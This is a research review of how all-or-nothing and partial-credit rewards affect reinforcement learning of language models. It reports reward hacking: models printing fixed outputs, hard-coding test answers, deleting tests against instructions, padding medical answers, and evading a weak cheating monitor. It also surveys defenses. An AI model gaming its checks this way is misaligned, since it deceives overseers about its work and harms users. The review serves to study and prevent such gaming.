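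In one example from Peng and colleagues, an agent refused to reveal a secret key but disclosed the hidden rule that told it to refuse. The judge decided the agent had kept its hidden instructions private, apparently because it had refused to share the key. They also found that judging several criteria in one call saved computation but reduced accuracy. Taking the majority verdict of several calls helped, with diminishing returns. Voting can correct mistakes that vary from call to call, but not those the judge makes every time.

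Very long rubrics make partial credit almost unavoidable. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine learning papers. It divided the work into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, about 400 per paper, and scored each replication by a weighted average. A judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 against expert labels, while GPT-4o-mini reached 0.59 and random guessing 0.49. Even a judge with 95% accuracy and independent errors would almost never mark all 400 requirements of a perfect replication as met.

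In *AdvancedIF*, training on examples raised the judge's F1 against expert verdicts from 0.52 to 0.66, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.73. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.72. It graded the benchmark responses in the paper's comparison of reward rules, so grading errors could account for part of the difference between the rules.

The list of criteria can also be wrong. The model that wrote the training criteria for *AdvancedIF* reached an F1 of 0.79 when compared with criteria written by experts.

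### One overall rating or separate verdicts

Bhattarai and colleagues prefer separate verdicts on each criterion to a single rating of the whole response, because independent errors average out. This argument assumes that an overall rating is about as noisy as a verdict on one criterion, and they didn't train a model on overall ratings for comparison. An overall rating might be less noisy, since the judge can consider how the parts fit together, or noisier, since the judge also has to decide how much each part matters.

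Figures from separate studies don't settle the question. Borgohain and Mariathas cite earlier work in which judge models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That is slightly above the 77.5% agreement among physicians on HealthBench criteria, but judging whole chat responses is a different task from checking medical criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped smaller judge models, which is closer to a direct comparison, but a judge can use a rubric and still give one overall rating. A fair comparison would need the same graders to grade the same responses both ways.

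### Tests that pass wrong programs

A test suite normally gives a program the same verdict every time, so its verdicts are almost perfectly consistent, but they can still be wrong. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *HARDTESTGEN* that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong. They give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A program that follows each path separately is fast enough on random trees, which are usually shallow, but too slow on a tree that is one long chain. A test suite without such a chain would accept the program.

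To find these cases, He and colleagues had a language model describe flawed solutions and write programs that generate inputs on which those solutions would fail. They took the expected outputs from correct human-written programs. They then compared their tests with those in TACO, using official contest verdicts as the truth. A test set's precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct programs that it accepts.

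| Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO: precision | TACO: recall | New tests: precision | New tests: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest problems | 96% | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Hardest problems | 18% | 90% | 56% | 95% |

The TACO tests had a precision of 63% on GPT-4o's programs for the hardest problems. Precision is low on hard problems partly because GPT-4o rarely solves them, so even a few wrong programs that pass the tests can outnumber the correct ones.

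Low precision affects both reward rules, because a wrong program can pass every test and earn 1 under either rule if the crucial test is missing. Low recall is a bigger problem for all-or-nothing grading, because one faulty test is enough to reject a correct program.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems with an all-or-nothing reward, once with each set of tests. On 105 held-out problems, pass@1 fell from 38.5% to 37.0% with the TACO tests and rose to 39.4% with the new ones. These differences are small, but the gap in pass@10 was larger, with 57.1% for the TACO tests and 64.8% for the new ones. With only one run each, this is moderate evidence that better tests improve training.

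### What exam researchers have found

Exam researchers also have to choose between all-or-nothing and partial-credit scoring. They often measure reliability, which is how consistently an exam distinguishes between students. A reliability of 1 means no measurement noise. Much of this noise comes from the choice of questions, so a scoring rule can be unreliable even if every grader applies it identically.

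In a multiple true-false question, a student judges several statements separately. In 37 medical exams from 2015, with 998 such questions of four statements each, all-or-nothing scoring had a reliability of 0.70. Reliability rose to 0.75 when students got either a quarter point for each statement they judged correctly or half a point for judging more than half of them correctly. To reach a reliability of 0.8, an exam would need 103 questions with all-or-nothing scoring but about 75 with either form of partial credit. The quarter-point rule made the questions rather easy, with an average score of 82%, compared with 66% under the half-point rule and 50% under all-or-nothing scoring.

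However, Tsai and Suen (1993), in *A Brief Report on a Comparison of Six Scoring Methods*, found no statistically significant differences in reliability between six ways of scoring these questions. Partial credit probably has a real but modest advantage.

Medical schools also apply all-or-nothing rules to whole exams. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) studied 147 students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam had a reliability above 0.75. A statistical model estimated that 94.7% of students would get the same overall result on a second, equivalent set of exams. But only about 5% of students failed, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47. The model estimated that a little more than half of those who failed would have passed the second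 time.

The model also estimated that only 36% of the students who failed lacked the required skills. Yet the combined decision had a higher kappa than any of the three exams alone, which ranged from 0.33 to 0.41, probably in part because failing at least one exam is less rare than failing a particular one. The combined decision classified a slightly smaller share of students correctly than the separate exams did, so whether the parts or the whole did better depended on the measure.

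In *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, Douglas simulated many combinations of tests and passing rules. Adding the scores worked well in almost all conditions, while rules that required passing every test had more mixed results.

Adding the scores can still hide failures that matter. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 surgical trainees performed eight procedures. Nine passed on the total score, but only one passed every procedure. Nine also passed under an intermediate rule that required the overall passing mark and a pass on at least half of the procedures. Only four trainees passed the emergency laparotomy, an urgent operation to open the abdomen, so at least five of the nine who passed overall had failed it.

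## Which rule is easier to game?

Reinforcement learning samples many thousands of responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, however they earned their scores. If a response can score well without doing the task, training may reinforce it, which is called reward hacking. Under partial credit, a model can raise its score by earning credit for the easy parts. All-or-nothing grading gives no credit for those parts alone, so the model has to get every part right or produce a flawed response that the grader accepts.

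### Rewarding programs that merely run

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in less common languages such as Lua. Their usual reward was all-or-nothing. In two extra runs, they gave a reward of 0.2 to any program that ran without an error but produced wrong output. The table shows pass@1 for Lua, in percent.

| Training reward | LiveCodeBench | Held-out Codeforces problems |
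|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 11.0 | – |
| All-or-nothing | 23.0 | 24.8 |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.6 | 13.3 |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.2 | 15.6 |

During training, the model's credit from the 0.2 reward grew faster than its credit from full passes. It often called its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". The Codeforces scores are better evidence of harm than the LiveCodeBench scores. Two other all-or-nothing runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6% on LiveCodeBench, so the difference there could be partly chance.

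The model settled on fixed strings because printing "0" always earns at least 0.2. Suppose an honest attempt passes every test with probability q, crashes with probability c, and otherwise runs but gives a wrong answer. Its average reward is q + 0.2(1 − q − c), which is more than 0.2 only if q is above c/4. A model whose programs crash 40% of the time would have to solve more than 10% of the problems before honest attempts earned more than 0.2 on average. Sijwali and Saha created a stronger version of this incentive by giving 0.6 for printing anything, but their pilot was too small to show whether the model exploited it.

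Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs for passing the public tests alone, and the model learned to hard-code the expected outputs. A pass rate over hidden tests is harder to exploit, since a program that prints a fixed string earns credit only for the tests it happens to pass. Flawed programs can still score well, though. A program that always prints "no" might pass half the tests on a yes-or-no problem, and the slow brute-force program in Li and colleagues' example passed 84%.

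### Medical answers that cover more and help less

The most thorough study of parts that are easy to satisfy is *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions. Each training question had a rubric of 20 to 30 criteria, and the reward was their weighted sum. The study then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

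Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral in a long text. Two judge models also compared the answers without a rubric. In the pairs where each had a clear preference, one chose the untrained model about two-thirds of the time and the other chose it 94% of the time.

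To see what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and graded them again. They compared the weighted sum with three other uses of the same criteria: all-or-nothing groups, one overall score from the judge, and their own method, ProRubric. The table shows the average change in reward, on a scale of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups | One overall score | ProRubric |
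|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that drops its key advice but names one more item scores about six points higher. As the derivation for the mean showed, a criterion with a fixed weight adds the same amount however good or bad the rest of the answer is, so training favors whatever is easiest to add. However, removing the key advice lowers the score only slightly under any of the four rewards. Even ProRubric's penalty of 2.2 is only about twice the effect of a harmless rewording.

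### Is the weighted sum to blame?

Longer answers, a biased judge or poor training data could also explain the drop in appropriateness, so the researchers changed each in turn. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
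| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, weak KL penalty | 25.8 | 28.8 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, partial credit within groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, all criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

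Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness. This doesn't fully rule out length as a cause, since the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. But ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones and scored almost ten points higher, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Fine-tuning on example answers from the same data collection, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the medical questions themselves weren't harmful. The strong KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, restored most of the appropriateness but eliminated two-thirds of the coverage gain. Combining ProRubric with a medium penalty gave a better trade-off than either alone, with appropriateness at 48.0 and coverage at 30.5.

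Changing the judge left the models in nearly the same order but greatly changed the size of the drop. The loss was 28 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, but 8 under a judge from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 versus 0.65), which is a reason to trust the larger figure somewhat more.

Combining the criteria differently helped, even with their wording unchanged. Grouping them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, about a third, and replacing the separate verdicts with one overall score recovered nearly 40%. ProRubric uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what the patient should do next. The model then rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending in a failure clause, a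 condition such as delaying urgent care that fails the whole group. The judge gives each group a single verdict, and the reward is the weighted share of groups that pass.

ProRubric did no better on appropriateness than the overall score did, and giving partial credit within its groups made little difference. The experiments are good evidence against adding up dozens of small criteria one by one, but they don't show that all-or-nothing groups are the best replacement. Putting every criterion into one group gave about the same appropriateness but lower coverage, probably because all the rollouts in about two-thirds of the rollout groups then got the same reward.

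All these versions still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material can still raise the total, and the model trained with it wrote answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The two judges who saw no rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved the model.

### Why some subjects suffered less

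The researchers repeated the experiment in three other domains and measured appropriateness by four general criteria: whether the answer addressed the main request first, suited the user, left out unhelpful material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The table compares the weighted-sum reward for two kinds of additions to an answer with the change in appropriateness after training.

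| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested substance | After training: weighted sum | After training: ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Science criteria often ask for a derivation, which a model can't supply by mentioning a term. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science answers. The science model instead got a higher reward by adding correct material that nobody had asked for. Two judges without a rubric disagreed on whether this made its answers worse. One preferred them in almost every pair, apparently because they were more complete, while the other usually preferred the untrained model's shorter answers. On ResearchQA, a benchmark where broad coverage is the goal, the weighted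 sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric.

Writing is the clearest exception. Unrequested material earned nearly as much reward there as in medicine, yet training made the answers more appropriate under both rewards. The researchers suggest that models trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of appending it, but they leave the question open. Rubrics also average 7.5 criteria in science and 27 to 32 in the other domains, so rubric length may matter more than subject.

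In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already found a similar reversal in medicine with a different model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Answers became more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Mahmoud and colleagues blame the rubrics' content, because 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something and only 8.6% to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted material.

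The rubric's criteria and the way the trainer combines the results both seem to account for part of the damage. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding one criterion requiring the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user raised appropriateness under the weighted sum by 8.2 points. Switching to ProRubric raised it by 10.8 points, and making both changes raised it by 17.1.

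### When a false pass is the easiest one

All-or-nothing grading gives no reward for partly correct outputs. A model gains nothing by naming one more item if its answer still fails another criterion, and a program that always prints "0" earns nothing unless "0" is the right output for every test. But if a model almost never solves the whole task, most of its passes may be wrong outputs that the grader accepts, and each of them earns the full reward.

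Suppose a rollout group has 16 programs. One passes every test through an exploit, and the other 15 are genuine but incorrect attempts that pass different shares of the tests.

| Program | Number | All-or-nothing: advantage | Pass rate: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and passes everything | 1 | +3.87 | +1.62 |
| Honest, passes 90% | 5 | −0.26 | +1.04 |
| Honest, passes 70% | 5 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
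| Honest, passes 50% | 5 | −0.26 | −1.26 |

Both rules reinforce the cheating program more than any other single program. But under the pass rate, the five nearly correct programs together get about three times as much positive advantage as the cheating one. The all-or-nothing reward makes only cheating more likely.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on contest problems with a reward for passing all the visible tests, and regularly evaluated it on held-out problems as it trained. Over all these evaluations, 82 to 91% of the passing programs were cheats, and only 5 to 8% of attempts passed without cheating. However, the prompts told the model to pass by any means necessary, and some explicitly allowed it to recognize the test inputs and print the expected outputs. Without that permission, the untrained model cheated in only about 1% of attempts. The experiment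 shows that an all-or-nothing reward can reinforce a shortcut once the model uses it, but not how often models find one unprompted.

Other studies measure how often finished models cheat. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems and access to some of the tests. The agents hard-coded answers on 0 to 2.1% of the 145 fair problems, but on 22 to 44% of the nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. In one of those nine, any pair of numbers with a certain property is a correct answer, but the tests accept only one particular pair, so an honest program has almost no chance of passing. The percentages for the nine problems represent only two to four cases per agent, but the difference is large.

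Later work suggests the same. In *Breaking Bad* (2026), models given tasks with contradictory tests often deleted a test or hard-coded an answer, despite instructions not to. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on its standard tasks but cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases, respectively, on harder versions with the same opportunities. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that recent models tried to obtain an answer without deriving it mostly on the hardest problems.

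Harder tasks don't always lead to more cheating, because cheating can become harder too. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheats made up 10 to 14% of the programs that passed the visible tests on LeetCode problems, a smaller share than on an easier benchmark. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted solution files for agents to find and observed less cheating when the files were better hidden. But a difficult shortcut may only delay cheating. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), models took longer to learn more complicated loopholes but eventually earned nearly the full reward from all of them. Cheating seems to depend on how easy the shortcut is compared with the honest solution.

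No study seems to have trained the same model under both rules and counted how often it gamed each one. The closest is probably *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain the decisions of automated policy checks. It compared a reward that checks the reasons exactly with seven flawed ones, including one that checks only the outcome. But these rewards differ in what the grader checks, not in how it combines the parts into a score.

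### What each rule makes profitable

Even without a direct comparison, we can calculate how much each trick increases the reward. The table shows the results for a ten-part response.

| Change to the response | All-or-nothing | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Five parts right; adds an easy sixth | 0 | 0.1 |
| Five parts right; fools the grader on a sixth | 0 | 0.1 |
| Nine parts right; fools the grader on the last | 1 | 0.1 |
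| Five parts right; fools the grader on all the others | 1 | 0.5 |

When the reward is the mean score across criteria, small tricks can raise it on every response, and a model can learn them one at a time. Under all-or-nothing grading, most of these tricks add no reward, but one that turns a nearly perfect response into a pass or fools the grader on every criterion adds much more. All-or-nothing grading therefore makes the most sense when false passes are very hard to get. Amazon's experience with long, repetitive answers suggests that it protects against padding only if the criteria are true requirements.

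In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to worry most about false passes. They assume that training finds the best trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model. Under that assumption, a reward that correctly ranks only the best tenth of responses does almost as well as a perfect one after moderate training, but a reward that misranks the best responses makes quality collapse as training continues. By this reasoning, ignoring the differences between failures does little harm in the long run, and giving a bad response the top score is the worst kind of error. The theory doesn't cover models that never produce one of the best responses, and partial credit is most useful for those models.

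### Defenses

Hidden tests are the simplest defense against gaming in coding tasks. In *FrogNano* (2026), the grader discards an agent's changes to the graded test files before running the hidden tests, so the agent can't raise its reward by weakening those tests. Hidden tests also catch programs that have memorized the visible answers. Under a pass-rate reward, however, the trainer should count only the hidden tests, because otherwise memorizing the visible answers would still earn credit.

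Hidden tests work less well for detecting cheating. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten tests per problem and flagged programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Some flagged programs were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Other programs passed all the tests using a rule of thumb that didn't solve the problem. Having a language model read the code was much more useful, and adding the hidden test results helped little.

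Other tests of model judges have been less encouraging. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested whether models could detect reward hacks in 517 records of coding work, about half of which contained one. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached a macro-F1 of 63% when it could compare several records and 45% when it saw them one at a time. The examples were long and deliberately subtle, which may explain the lower scores, and newer models may do better.

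Detecting cheating helps in training only if the penalty is large enough. Jiang and colleagues trained a monitor to recognize cheating from the model's internal activity and subtracted a penalty from the reward based on the monitor's confidence.

| Largest possible penalty | Cheats among passing programs | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82–91% | 5–8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
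| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 or 10 | 1–5% | 27–32% |

A penalty of 0.5 leaves even a confidently detected cheat with a reward of 0.5, while an honest failure earns 0. A penalty of 1 makes the two rewards equal, and it eliminated cheating in longer runs. Partial credit might make a smaller penalty sufficient, because an honest program that passes 80% of the tests would then earn more than a detected cheat, but the study didn't include this test. The model can also learn to evade a weak monitor. When the penalty depended on word patterns in the code, cheating eventually returned to 46% of passing programs, and the monitor no longer detected most of it.

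In rubric grading, gates and failure clauses prevent a model from making up for a serious fault with extra material. In the edit test, a needless medical test lowered the reward by 1.4 points under grouping alone and by 5.8 points under ProRubric, which adds failure clauses. The effect on the trained model was smaller. Removing the clauses reduced appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, which is within the variation between runs.

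These defenses depend on the judge strictly requiring every condition to be met. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to accept a criterion with several conditions only if the response met all of them, but 36% of the false credits they analyzed still came from criteria that were only partly met. ProRubric may have the same weakness, since satisfying part of a criterion raised its reward by 3.3 points in the edit test, compared with 2.2 under the weighted sum. A trainer can reduce the risk by having the judge decide each condition separately and combining the verdicts with a program, although each extra verdict is another chance to reject a good response by mistake.

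Better criteria can also make easy parts less useful for gaining reward. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare the two highest-scoring responses to each prompt, write criteria that distinguished them, and repeat the process. The responses came from strong models, so the new criteria separated excellent answers from good ones. Training on the improved rubrics instead of the initial ones raised the HealthBench score from 0.30 to 0.35.

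Held-out criteria can reveal gaming, though they don't prevent it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regularly grades the model with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and treats a large gap between their scores as a sign of reward hacking. This catches a model that fools its training judge, but not one that honestly satisfies an incomplete rubric, because both judges use the same criteria. To detect that, a developer needs criteria that the model never trains on, or judges who see no rubric.

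Such checks have to start early. In repeated runs of the medical experiment, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps. Developers may then want to add the held-out criteria to the training rubric, which the extra criterion about scope and relevance came close to doing. That can improve the model, but developers can then no longer use those criteria as an independent test of whether it improved.
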